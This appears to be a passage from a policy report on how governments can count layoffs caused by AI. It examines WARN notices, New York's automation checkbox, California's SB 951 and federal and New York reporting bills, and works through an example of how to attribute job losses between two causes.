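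Remote work makes the count harder still. A claims handler who works from home could be counted at the office they report to, the office where their manager sits or the company's headquarters, and the choice changes the percentage. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, notes that courts have not agreed on which office to use and that the Labor Department is considering a rule that would count remote staff with a central office.

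### Do employers comply?

In *Dislocated Workers*, Morra (1993) presented the first of GAO's two audits of the act to a Senate subcommittee. The auditors examined 650 layoffs from 1990 in 11 states, each affecting at least 50 people at an employer with 100 or more workers, and found that 64 percent were exempt from the notice requirement. The one-third rule alone excluded 317 of them. Under that rule, one manufacturer laid off 475 of its 1,700 workers and owed them no notice.

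The auditors then looked for notices from 149 closures that did seem to meet the criteria. For 54 percent of them, the state had no notice on file. The auditors also examined a national sample of 397 notices and found that 29 percent gave workers less than 60 days.

The second audit covered the whole country in 2001 and gave similar results. Of 8,350 closures and mass layoffs, 24 percent appeared to fall under the act. That included 82 percent of closures but 13 percent of mass layoffs, mostly because the one-third rule left out layoffs affecting about 415,000 workers. Employers filed notice for 36 percent of the events that seemed to be covered. Among the closures, 54 percent again had no notice. Of the notices filed, 68 percent gave the full 60 days, and 7 percent came after the layoff had happened.

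These figures may overstate how often employers broke the law. The auditors found layoffs through claims for unemployment benefit and could not contact the employers about each one, so some events may have been exempt for reasons the data didn't show. Some employers had paid workers instead of giving notice, or had asked them to sign away the right to it, often in exchange for severance pay. Employers also filed 5,349 notices in 2001 for what appeared to be only 1,974 covered events, so many evidently gave notice when they didn't have to, which the law encourages.

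*Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski, 2024) measures the act's effect using a government survey of about 45,000 people who had lost their jobs since 1986. The share who had received at least a month's written notice rose from about 9 percent in 1990–1991 to about 20 percent in 1992–1993 and has stayed near that level since. Earlier research had found almost no effect, but its data ended in 1991. The effect may have been delayed because many employers did not know what the act required, and because workers, who must sue to enforce it, filed few cases in its first two years.

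The increase appeared in every region at about the same time, which is consistent with a national law causing it, although another national change could also have caused it. State laws that covered more employers and smaller layoffs had no visible effect on how many workers got notice, but the expansions were modest and the state samples small. The effect was much clearer in New York, where the median notice rose from nearly 60 days to nearly 90 when the state raised the required period from 60 to 90 days in 2009. There was no such rise in Illinois, which kept the 60-day period.

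Employers that give notice seem to follow the length the law sets, so a drafter who sets a longer period can expect them to give longer notice. Getting more employers to give notice at all is harder. Even with the act in force, about four in five people in the survey had less than a month's written warning, or none.

Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. In 1993, GAO suggested that Congress make the Labor Department responsible for enforcing the act. Congress has not done so, according to GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993).

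### Notices as an early signal for officials

Even with these gaps, the notices are useful to labour ministries. Krolikowski and Lunsford collected about 75,000 notices from 33 states, covering more than 8 million workers. In the 2008–2009 recession, the number of workers in the notices rose sharply in October 2008, two months before layoffs rose sharply in the government's employer survey in December.

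They then tested whether notices in one month predict a state's job losses in the next two, after allowing for recent trends in unemployment, employment and benefit claims. An extra 1,000 workers under notice was followed by about 270 more new benefit claims the next month, which is small compared with a state average of about 10,000. It was also followed by employment growth that was about 2,100 jobs lower over the next two months, a large difference given that a state's average monthly growth was about 2,600.

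However, an official could not use the notices to count jobs lost to AI. Between 2014 and 2019, notices covered about 270,000 workers a year, while private employers laid off or discharged about 17 million, so roughly 1.5 percent of the losses appeared in the notices. The notices work as a signal in a recession because large and small employers cut jobs at the same time. If AI replaced staff in small batches or through unfilled vacancies, the notices might hardly change while employment fell.

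### What longer notice does for workers and firms

There is little American evidence on how notice affects workers. In GAO's first audit, 47 percent of 251 employers that had given notice thought their workers found jobs sooner because of it, but these employers had a reason to think well of what they did. Fallick and colleagues note that the effect of federal notices on workers still needs research.

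Sweden has better data. By law, a Swedish employer must give one to six months' notice, depending on how long the worker has been there. Many white-collar agreements add six months for people over 55 with ten years' service. Cederlöf and colleagues compared white-collar workers on either side of that age, using people aged 52 to 58 who received notice between 2005 and 2016. They reasoned that workers just over 55 should differ from those just under it only in the notice they are entitled to.

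Being over the age limit lengthened notice by an average of 2.6 months, from 6.7 months. The older group stayed with their employer 1.3 months longer and spent about 1.3 months less out of work. Their pay fell by 6.1 percent in their next job, compared with 9.3 percent for the younger group. They also earned 11 percent more in the calendar year after the notice. The difference in earnings had disappeared by the second year, so longer notice reduced the initial loss but had no lasting effect on earnings.

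Some Swedish firms pay workers to accept shorter notice. Being over the age limit also raised severance pay by about half a month's wages. To separate the effects of money and time, Cederlöf and colleagues looked at people who lost their jobs alongside coworkers over 55, because such groups tend to negotiate better severance for everyone. An extra month of notice reduced time out of work by 0.6 months over two years. About an extra month's salary in severance increased time out of work by 1.5 months and did not raise later wages.

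A law does not have to ban employers from paying workers in place of notice. In the model that Cederlöf and colleagues use, a firm buys out the notice only when keeping a worker on would cost it more than the notice is worth to that worker, so both can gain. The workers who accept may be those who would gain least from looking for a new job while still employed. But the state also has an interest in notice. GAO found that when American employers pay instead of giving notice, the state is less likely to send advisers before workers leave. A law can allow the payment and still require the employer to notify the ministry.

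Longer notice also has costs for firms. Besides the fall in productivity among workers under notice, firms keep people on for longer than they need them, which Cederlöf and colleagues value at about a third of a month's earnings per worker. They estimate a modest net gain of about 30 percent of a month's earnings. This estimate is based on older white-collar staff who already had more than six months' notice, so it may not carry over to an American claims handler whose notice goes from nothing to 60 days.

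American employers report relatively few problems with giving notice of layoffs. In the first GAO audit, 61 percent of those surveyed said preparing the notices cost less than $500, though 29 percent saw productivity fall. In the second audit, 17 of the 23 employers interviewed said some staff had resigned after the notice. Only two called this a hardship, and two had experienced sabotage.

### Whom a notice does not reach

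Swedish law entitles workers to notice no matter how few are laid off. At the office of 600, all 108 people would get one to six months' notice, depending on length of service. A Swedish employer must also notify the public employment service when it plans to lay off at least five workers at one plant within three months, so it would have to report these cuts.

A smaller change to the American rules, counting layoffs over a year instead of 90 days, would not make the federal act require notice from the office, because 108 people are only 18 percent of its staff. The act would also have to drop the one-third rule. With a threshold of 50 layoffs in a year, an owner that had planned all the cuts in January would then have to notify everyone, but one that decided month by month would not cross the threshold until the sixth batch, after 45 people had left without warning.

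The federal act does not count contractors as employees of the business where they work, so a firm that cancels a contract with an outside call centre owes the agents there no notice. Their own employer may owe them notice, but it could claim that losing the client was unforeseeable. The client knew about its AI plan all along, but federal law doesn't require it to tell the contractor's staff.

No notice period could help with the 72 vacancies either. The people who left chose to go, and nobody can notify the people the office would otherwise have hired.

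## Asking employers whether AI caused the layoffs

A federal WARN notice does not have to give a reason for the layoff. New York, California and Connecticut have each tried to fix this by asking employers about technology in the notice. The difficulty is deciding how much of a job loss is due to AI rather than other causes.

### New York's checkbox

In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's labor department to collect more information from employers that file layoff notices. Since March 2025, the department has asked employers to tick a box in the filing system if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if they tick it, to name the technology.

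By May 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices, and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The companies gave reasons such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation. Opponents of California's bill described this result as no employer blaming AI alone, but New York's question covers much more than layoffs caused only by AI.

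Few firms in the New York Fed's survey reported AI-related layoffs, so a low number would be unsurprising, but zero is harder to believe. If one in 50 of the companies filing notices had cut jobs partly because of AI, and all of them answered honestly, the chance that none of 160 would tick the box is 0.98<sup>160</sup>, or about 4 percent. If the true share were one in 20, the chance would be about 0.03 percent. So either AI played almost no part in New York's large layoffs that year, or some employers left the box blank when they should have ticked it.

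Employers had several reasons to leave the box blank. The state added the question without amending its WARN law, and National Law Review points out that employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as "technological innovation or automation", or whether it must be the sole cause of the layoffs or only a contributing factor. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Newsweek that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Employers that tick the box also have to answer a follow-up question.

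### Why Challenger's count is so much higher

*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026. That was 21 percent of all the cuts the firm recorded. In the same months of 2025, it counted 54,694 AI-related cuts. AI was again a leading reason for cuts in November, after three quiet months. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the companies now citing AI included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology firms.

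Much of the gap between this count and New York's zero exists because the two sources measure different things. Challenger counts the job cuts that employers announce nationwide and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. New York receives notices only of actual layoffs in the state that are large enough to fall under its law. If a company says it will cut 4,000 jobs over two years, Challenger can add all 4,000 at once, even if many of those people later resign or retire. The company files nothing in New York until it is about to lay off enough people at a site there.

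Challenger counts jobs while New York counts companies, which matters when a few large firms account for many of the cuts. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced it was laying off about 4,000 people, 40 percent of its staff. Those cuts equal almost 3 percent of Challenger's total for the year, but they would be one notice among 160 in New York's files, if they appeared there at all. The periods also differ, since most of New York's first year fell in 2025, before Challenger's figures rose steeply.

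Challenger's total can also include jobs cut to pay for AI or because an employer expects AI to make the remaining staff faster. The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, which examined SB 951, noted that technology companies led layoff announcements in April 2026 while citing their spending on AI.

Employers have more reason to play up AI to investors than on a state form, so Challenger's figure is probably too high as a count of jobs that AI has already taken over, while New York's is almost certainly too low. Neither source measures how many of the lost jobs would still exist without AI, which is what a labour ministry needs to know.

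### How California's bill changed

California's legislature had both sets of figures when it debated SB 951. The bill changed several times before the governor signed it on September 30, 2026. The table compares three versions. Cal-WARN is California's existing layoff notice law.

| | March version | June version | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Separate AI notice, 90 days ahead | Separate AI notice, 60 days ahead | Extra contents in the existing 60-day notice |
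| Size | 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce, whichever is less, over 12 months | 50 workers in 30 days | Cal-WARN's existing thresholds |
| AI's role in the cuts | "in whole or primarily" | "in whole" | "in whole or in substantial part" |
| Contractors and public employers | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| First bid on other jobs | At employers with more than 100 workers | At employers with more than 100 workers | None |
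| When hiring stops because of AI | Notice to state and local officials | Notice to the state | A state study, due by January 2028 |
| Details of the technology | The system, its supplier and the reason for using it | The type of system and its supplier | The type of system |

### The spring version

The March version would have given workers the most protection. Workers losing their jobs to AI would have had a "right of first bid" on other positions at the same employer, and large employers could not have dismissed them during the 90 days. Employers would also have had to tell officials when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

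This version would also have counted cuts over 12 months, so the office of 600 that loses 108 people in small monthly batches would have had to give notice if AI was the main cause. The later versions count layoffs over 30 days, so the office does not have to give notice under them.

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that AI differs from earlier technology because it reaches many industries at once, while assembly lines changed only factories. It also argued that employers are adopting AI even where it can't yet do the work, leaving the remaining staff to work harder. The longer notice period would give people time to retrain, and the state would get its own data on job losses from the notices.

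Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to almost every part of the bill. According to the April analysis by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, they said it could require a layoff notice from an employer that eliminated positions but moved everyone into new jobs. They also said that naming the system and explaining why the company used it could reveal trade secrets, and that the ban on dismissals had no exception for misconduct. The bill let people with no connection to the employer report it to the state's Labor Commissioner, and the groups expected speculative press articles to prompt complaints.

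Some of these were fair criticisms of the drafting. The committee's own staff asked whether the bill should allow dismissal for cause, and the legislature soon added an exception for "reasonable and substantiated cause". The complaint about zero layoffs was also correct, because the March definition covered "the elimination of employment positions" whether or not anyone lost a job. But that wording was the bill's best chance of catching gradual cuts, and the May version narrowed it to eliminations "resulting in layoffs".

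Public schools already follow a legal timetable for layoff notices, and their union agreements often give laid-off staff a right to return in order of seniority. A new right of first bid for workers displaced by AI could put those workers ahead of colleagues whom the same school laid off for lack of money.

### From "in whole" to "in substantial part"

In May, the legislature cut the bill's notice period to 60 days and required AI to be the cause "in whole". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a 2023 bill that would have lengthened Cal-WARN's notice to 90 days, so the shorter period may have improved the bill's chances. The Chamber's coalition called the changes "modest improvements" but still objected to the threshold of 25 workers, the inclusion of contractors and the disclosures about technology. It pointed out that an employer making layoffs for economic reasons does not have to publish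 its accounts or forecasts.

The June version raised the threshold to 50 workers, matching Cal-WARN, and dropped the duty to justify the use of AI. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, another business opponent, then criticised the "in whole" wording. It said the bill depended on "a fact that is nearly impossible to establish", because economic conditions, budgets and reorganisations influence layoffs alongside technology. It cited New York's 160 notices as evidence.

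The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that a layoff is unlikely ever to be due to AI alone. It proposed widening the wording from "in whole" to "in whole or in substantial part", and the bill's author, Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, accepted. Under "in whole", nearly every employer could have said that the duty did not apply to it, and the Chamber's coalition had welcomed that wording as a narrower test. The Leadership Group, which also opposed the bill, helped to bring about the broader test by showing that the narrower one was unworkable.

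The committee also moved the layoff rules into Cal-WARN because it feared that two overlapping laws would confuse employers. A community college, for example, might have owed one kind of notice to its employees and another to its contractors. The move removed the right of first bid and the limits on dismissal, and it excluded the contractors and public employers that Cal-WARN doesn't cover. Unions got a better definition of an AI layoff, but without most of the provisions the bill had attached to it.

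The duty to report a permanent stop to hiring stayed in the bill until later in the summer, when the legislature replaced it with the state study. The final law also drops the requirement to name the company that developed, sold or leased the system.

The Chamber also wanted the legislature to wait for a state review of Cal-WARN. Newsom had ordered the review in May, giving agencies 180 days to recommend changes. *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?* (Burns, 2026) describes the review as an effort to make Cal-WARN a better early-warning tool. Newsom signed SB 951 about seven weeks before the review was due, together with three other laws on AI and surveillance at work. *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had pressed for a package of eight AI bills and tied it to their support for a presidential run.

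### What California employers must now write

An employer that already owes a Cal-WARN notice must add information to it if AI or other automated technology caused the layoff in whole or in substantial part. The employer must state how many of the layoffs are "substantially due" to the technology, with their occupations and locations, and describe the type of system and the job functions it will take over. The notice must also say "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. California's Employment Development Department will publish summaries of these notices and a quarterly total.

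SB 951 does not define "substantial", so employers will have to interpret it themselves until a court or agency does. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), the law leaves unchanged the existing penalties for failing to give the required notice. It adds no penalty specifically for an employer that sends its notice on time but wrongly leaves out AI.

The law's start date is unclear. Giella gives July 2027, but the final text published by GovBuddy contains no start date, and California laws without one normally take effect on January 1 of the following year. The July date may come from SB 947, a law on automated dismissals that Newsom signed the same day and that starts on July 1, 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). An employer planning layoffs for early 2027 would be safer to assume the law starts in January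 2027.

The Employment Development Department told the legislature that a January 2027 start might not be feasible because it would have to change its computer systems. It estimated the cost at $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. That estimate was for the broader spring bill, so the final law may cost less.

### Connecticut and the proposals elsewhere

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026, has been in force since October. Giella reports that it requires employers to state in WARN notices whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change. "Connected" is a looser test than California's and closer to New York's "contributed". But Connecticut put the requirement in a statute, so its employers have less reason than New York's to treat the question as optional. The law is too new for us to learn much from its results.

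New York legislators have proposed a stronger rule, the automation displacement protection act. It would apply to businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state and would use the same words as California's law, "in whole or in substantial part". It would count cuts over 12 months, as the March version of SB 951 did, and include large reductions in working hours. Affected workers would get a 90-day transition period with continued work, equivalent pay or retraining. Neither this bill nor a separate New York proposal for annual reports on AI and jobs has become law yet.

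At the federal level, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act uses the phrase "substantial factor" and calls for a percentage given in good faith. The percentage is worth drafters' attention because every state law so far begins with a yes-or-no question.

### One hundred layoffs with two causes

Suppose a claims office in California has 180 handlers. Over a year, the number of claims falls by a third because the insurer has lost customers, and an AI system takes over a third of the work on each remaining claim. The office now needs only 80 handlers (two-thirds of two-thirds of 180), so it lays off 100 in one month.

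AI's share of the 100 layoffs is either 40 or 60 percent, depending on which cause is counted first. If the lost customers are counted first, they reduced the number of workers the office needed from 180 to 120, which accounts for 60 layoffs. AI then reduced it to 80, which accounts for the other 40. If AI is counted first, it reduced the number from 180 to 120, and the lost customers account for only 40 layoffs. The arithmetic doesn't make either order more correct.

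Real employers face the same ambiguity without such neat numbers. Each wording deals with it differently.

| Wording | Does the example count as an AI layoff? |
|---|---|
| "Contributed" (New York's form) | Yes |
| Connected to AI (Connecticut) | Yes |
| "In whole or primarily" (SB 951 in March) | Unclear for the layoff as a whole, since AI's share is 40 or 60 percent; yes if the state counts job by job, since both 40 and 60 exceed 25 |
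| "In whole" (SB 951 in June) | No for the layoff as a whole; job by job, no if AI took 40 jobs and yes if it took 60, because the threshold is 50 |
| "In whole or in substantial part" (SB 951 as passed) | Almost certainly yes, but the employer could report 40, 60 or all 100 jobs |
| "Substantial factor" with a percentage (federal draft) | Probably yes, with a percentage between 40 and 60 |

The broad wordings look best here, but they work less well when AI plays a small part. If AI had saved only 5 percent of the time on each claim and the office had lost just over half its customers, it would still lay off 100 people, but AI would account for only 4 to 9 of them. An honest employer would still have to tick New York's box. AI tools are now so common that, if everyone answered honestly, New York would eventually receive many ticks and could not tell which ones mattered. "In substantial part"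 excludes a case like this, but people could dispute what counts as "substantial".

A percentage avoids that argument, because the employer can report 5 or 50 percent without deciding whether either is substantial. But the drafter has to specify what the percentage measures. In the example, it could be the share of the 100 jobs that AI eliminated or the share of each person's work that AI took over (a third). "Good faith" also protects an employer that picks whichever order gives the smaller number.

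Companies' public explanations are often no clearer. When Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced its cuts, he wrote that "we're not making this decision because we're in trouble" and that profits were growing. Employers are unlikely to come much closer to admitting that AI was the sole cause of a layoff, yet he also credited smaller and flatter teams. Salesforce cut about 4,000 customer service jobs after AI agents began handling half of its customer interactions, so AI would easily count as causing those cuts "in substantial part". Amazon attributed 16,000 job cuts in January 2026 to its wish to make decisions faster, and did not have to say whether AI was part of the reason.

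Reuters reported in March 2026 that Meta was planning layoffs partly to offset the cost of AI infrastructure and partly because it expected AI to make its staff more efficient. California's law applies only when the technology is "replacing or automating employment positions". It would cover jobs cut because AI now does the work, but not jobs cut to pay for data centers. It is less clear whether it would cover jobs cut because AI is expected to do the work next year.

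### Asking a question that employers can answer

A drafter could avoid much of this problem by asking a more specific question than what caused the layoffs, such as "At today's level of demand, how many of these jobs would you have kept if you were not using AI?" In the example, the answer is 40, because the office would have needed 120 people for the remaining claims and has kept 80. The question fixes the order in which the employer counts the causes, with demand before AI. A company that has prepared a costed proposal, as Calder did, already has most of the figures. Burns advised California employers in August to keep records of the AI systems that influence their staffing plans, and those records would also help an inspector check the answer.

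This question would still miss some cases. If an insurer replaces an outside call centre with AI, the call centre loses work but has no AI of its own to report. The end of a contract was a common reason for layoffs in New York's notices, and the form doesn't show whether the client had switched to AI. A drafter could add a question about why the contract ended, though the call centre may not know.

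It would also help to require every layoff notice to list the departing workers' main tasks and who or what will do them next. California requires a description of automated job functions only from employers that have already decided that AI was a substantial cause, so an employer can avoid the description by naming another cause. Requiring the same information from every employer that files a notice would also meet the business groups' complaint about unequal treatment, because AI layoffs and ordinary ones would involve the same paperwork.

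Duties that apply only to AI layoffs give employers a reason to name another cause. The March version of SB 951 included several such duties. The law as passed requires only a heading and a few paragraphs, so employers have much less reason to hide AI's role. If a legislature wants both honest answers and a right of first bid, it would do better to give that right to everyone in a large layoff, whatever the cause.

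## Collecting regular reports on AI and jobs

Unlike a layoff notice, a regular report can include the number of jobs an employer leaves unfilled. As of December 2026, no US employer has to file regular reports on AI and jobs. Congress is considering a bill that would require quarterly reports, and New York's legislature has passed one that would require yearly reports.

### The federal bill

The federal proposal is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (S. 3108), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in November 2025. It would cover all publicly traded companies and federal agencies. Private companies would have to report only if the Labor Department's rules included them, and the department would have 180 days to write those rules. Calder is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders and without shares to trade, so it would not have to report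 unless the rules included it.

Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an employer would report four figures for its US operations:

- people it laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work
- people it hired because it was bringing in AI
- posts it had decided not to fill because AI had taken over their functions
- people it was retraining, or helping to retrain, because of AI.

In each case AI has to be a substantial reason, much as in California's layoff notices. The employer would also report an industry code, and the department could ask for more information. But the bill itself does not require employers to report occupations or locations, so an official could learn that an insurer had laid off 300 people without learning that they were claims handlers or where they worked.

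The wording on unfilled posts needs fixing because it can miss some cancelled posts and count others twice. It covers posts that someone held during "the prior quarter". If a handler leaves in January and Calder cancels the post in May, the post counts. If Calder waits until August to cancel it, the post doesn't count, because nobody held it between April and June. A post vacated and cancelled in January could count twice, because it fits the wording in both the first and second quarters.

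The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the department's statistical agency, would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Every second summary would include an analysis of AI's net effect on jobs. The data may include figures for named companies. The bill allows only private companies to file confidentially, which suggests that listed companies' figures could be public. If so, staff and journalists could compare a company's report with what it had told investors.

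The bill contains no penalty for failing to file, and Policy Soup's tracking page, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), lists it as still in committee. Two Democrats, Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, James Moylan, introduced a House version in June 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) sets the same duties and deadlines as the earlier bill.

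### New York's AI Labor Information Act

New York's bill, S8706-B in the Senate and A9581-B in the Assembly, has gone further. The Senate passed it on June 4, 2026, days after the Assembly did, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), covers any business operating in the state that has more than 50 employees or is publicly traded. Earlier drafts, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026), set the threshold at 100 employees, and the first draft covered only businesses resident in the state.

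By March 1 each year, a business would estimate three numbers for the previous calendar year: employees who lost their jobs or some of their hours, employees it hired or gave more hours, and previously filled posts it decided not to refill. AI would have to be the reason "in full or in part", a much looser test than the federal one. The business would also describe what it uses AI for, how often and for how long, who oversees it, and how it protects sensitive personal data.

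Some of these numbers would be hard to interpret because the same total would include people who lost two hours a week and people who lost their jobs. The bill also does not limit the count to jobs in New York, so Calder might have to report its German job cuts to the state. The labor department could solve both problems when it designs the form, because the bill lets it add requirements.

The department would publish a report within 120 days of the deadline, with totals by industry, location and size of business. The *President's Message* (2026) from the New York State AFL-CIO, a union federation that supports the bill, describes the employers' reports as publicly available. The bill requires only the department's report to be published, so a claims handler could not look up Calder's.

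As of December 5, 2026, there is no sign that Governor Hochul has signed or vetoed the bill. Its sponsors and several unions publicly urged her to sign it in August. The law firm Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026) noted that governors often receive bills near the end of the year, and that she might sign in exchange for a later first deadline. She negotiated changes to at least five of the 61 other bills she decided in November, according to Clark's *Full list* (2026).

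That batch also included 21 vetoes, one of them for a bill requiring AI systems to warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Hochul called the bill an inflexible, "one-size-fits-all" rule that might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Free speech is less of an issue for a staffing report, but she could again object that the rule is inflexible, because a business with 51 employees would have to answer the same questions as a multinational.

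A later deadline for the first reports would be sensible. Under the present text, they would be due on March 1, 2027, and cover 2026, when employers had no reason to record which jobs they had left unfilled because of AI.

### Posts that nobody fills

Employers can cut many jobs by not replacing people who leave. If a tenth of an insurer's 800 claims handlers leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will have 583 after three years, a loss of 217 jobs without any layoffs.

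The New York Fed's survey suggests that this matters, since many more AI-using firms reported reduced hiring than layoffs. Similarly, Liya Palagashvili, of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, testified that employment trends among young workers in occupations exposed to AI look more like slower hiring than layoffs, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI's Impact on US Workforce*. She also warned that some of the slowdown began before modern generative AI, so AI can't be the whole explanation. Will Rinehart told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that AI may also have changed how people search for jobs and made it harder for inexperienced applicants to stand out. If so, an employer could honestly report that it left no posts unfilled because of AI while young people still struggled to find work.

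Both bills count only jobs that someone used to hold. A growing insurer that buys an AI agent instead of creating 50 claims handler jobs has nothing to report.

California's definition would include that insurer if it had also stopped hiring handlers for good. SB 951 defines a technological cessation in hiring as permanently ending hiring or contracting for an occupation or position, at least partly because of the employer's use of AI or other automation. The definition applies even if people still do the job and the total number of positions has not fallen. An early draft also covered reductions in hiring. Without that provision, an employer can avoid the definition by hiring one handler a year or by calling the freeze temporary. A count of unfilled posts would include many of those cases, so a drafter needs both the definition and the count.

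The Employment Development Department's study replaced the duty to report these halts in hiring. It could address whether employers should have to give public notice of them, how soon, what the notice should contain, what the state should do with it, and how to keep the information accurate. However, the law requires only "one or more" of four items, one of which is a summary of existing research, so the department could meet its duty without recommending anything.

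### How late the figures would arrive

Suppose that both bills were in force for all of 2027 and that everyone filed and published on the last permitted day.

| Job loss | Quarterly report filed | Quarterly figures published | Yearly report filed | Yearly figures published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2027 | April 30, 2027 (3.5 months later) | May 30, 2027 (4.5 months) | March 1, 2028 (13.5 months) | June 29, 2028 (17.5 months) |
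| December 15, 2027 | January 30, 2028 (1.5 months) | February 29, 2028 (2.5 months) | March 1, 2028 (2.5 months) | June 29, 2028 (6.5 months) |

The yearly report is slowest to cover jobs lost in January, because the employer doesn't count them until the year ends. But under New York's 90-day notice rule, an employer planning a large layoff for January 15, 2027, would have to notify the state by October 17, 2026.

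Calder laid off its 300 handlers in June of the second year. New York would publish the figures at the end of the following June, 21 months after Calder costed the cuts. By then the handlers would have found other work or stopped looking. The state might use the figures to plan training courses or estimate the cost of benefits, but they would come too late to warn anyone at Calder.

Calder began leaving the 200 posts unfilled in the autumn of the first year, so its report the next March could have shown the first of them three months before the layoffs. But Calder did not start using the AI agent for claims until that March, so an employer in its position could reasonably conclude that the earlier vacancies were not due to its "use" of AI. The federal wording, which refers to replacement or automation by AI, raises the same doubt. Adding "or planned use" would remove that doubt.

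Neither bill requires employers to report their plans. A question about expected changes over the next 12 months would be easy to add, though the New York Fed's experience suggests that many of the answers would be wrong. Officials would have to treat the answers as forecasts and compare them with what employers later did.

### Whether employers can count jobs lost to AI

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, groups the federal bill with five others: the Economy of the Future Commission Act, the AI Workforce Training Act, the Workforce of the Future Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. Members of Congress introduced all six between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the bills mainly aim to collect better data on AI and work, and to fund training through pilots, grants and tax credits.

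GovAI has good reason to doubt that employers can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. In the earlier example of an office that lost 100 jobs partly to AI and partly to falling demand, AI's share was 40 or 60, depending on which cause came first. Under the federal bill, the employer could report either number, or all 100. Ten identical offices could therefore report as few as 400 job losses in total or as many as 1,000. Under New York's looser test, each office would consistently report 100, but it would also report 100 if AI had played only a minor part.

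Adding up honest reports would not give AI's net effect on jobs either. If an insurer uses AI to cut its prices and a rival without AI loses customers and lays off 50 people, the rival reports no AI-related layoffs. The first insurer may report the salespeople it hires to serve its new customers as jobs that AI created.

A biased count can still show a trend if the bias stays the same. That is a reasonable assumption for a quarterly series over a year or two, but less so over longer periods, because employers' reasons for mentioning AI change with the mood of investors and the public. Shared definitions would also help. PYMNTS reported that Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, urged lawmakers to set them so that they could compare "apples to apples". New York's bill does not define AI, and most office software now includes some.

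Employers also object to the breadth of the reports. The CHRO Association, which represents human resources chiefs, called New York's bill the most expansive regime of its kind in the country, covering almost every large employer with operations in the state. Employers would have to report how often and for how long their staff use AI. An insurer with hundreds of staff using AI assistants would struggle to do this, and the state could not tell from the answers whose work was at risk. The legislature could drop those questions and keep the three employment figures.

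The federal bill would burden employers less. The Labor Department could add the questions to an existing government survey and accept the answers there, and it would have to scale private companies' duties to their size. But an ordinary survey reaches only a sample of firms, so using one would reduce the burden partly by giving up the complete count.

In *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), Hawley defended the bill by citing forecasts that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The monthly unemployment rate would show a rise that large even without reports from employers. The reports would be more useful if the losses were smaller or confined to a few industries, where national figures could hide them.

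GovAI also doubts that good data would be enough if AI's effects come faster than those of earlier technologies, because the government may not be able to expand training quickly enough. It sees a risk in overreacting too, since money spent on job losses that never happen is not available for other needs. Besides improving the data, it suggests strengthening unemployment insurance, designing labor policies that can expand as AI's effects grow, and planning for drastic change. These suggestions make sense partly because the government can act on them before anyone agrees on how many jobs AI has taken.

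### Surveys, payroll records and usage data

Officials could also measure AI's effects without asking employers for explanations. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, reviewed the federal data sources that might replace employer reports and concluded that none can yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labor market.

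The government's monthly household survey, which produces the unemployment rate, is hard to use for a single occupation, and its response rate has fallen over the past decade. Federal surveys of businesses often record AI adoption only as yes or no and do not link the answers to what happens to those businesses' workers. Calder would answer yes whether it had bought a tool for summarising emails or an agent that settles claims.

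Weekly claims for unemployment benefit arrive much faster. But in some years most unemployed people did not apply, and people without recent work usually can't. That excludes many of the young applicants whom employers have stopped hiring. In California, Governor Newsom ordered the state to build a public dashboard of AI's effects on employment by August 2026, using unemployment insurance data, according to the law firm Duane Morris. If the dashboard relied on benefit claims, it would miss most of the effect of hiring freezes.

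The same insurance system collects better data through the earnings reports that employers send to the state for each worker every quarter. The Census Bureau uses these records to follow people from job to job. The data take four to six months to appear and show the industry but not the occupation. Some states have started collecting job titles, hours and locations as well. With those additions, the records would show an insurer's claims handlers falling from 800 to 583, including posts left empty, even if the insurer never mentioned AI. They would still omit independent contractors and could not show why the number fell.

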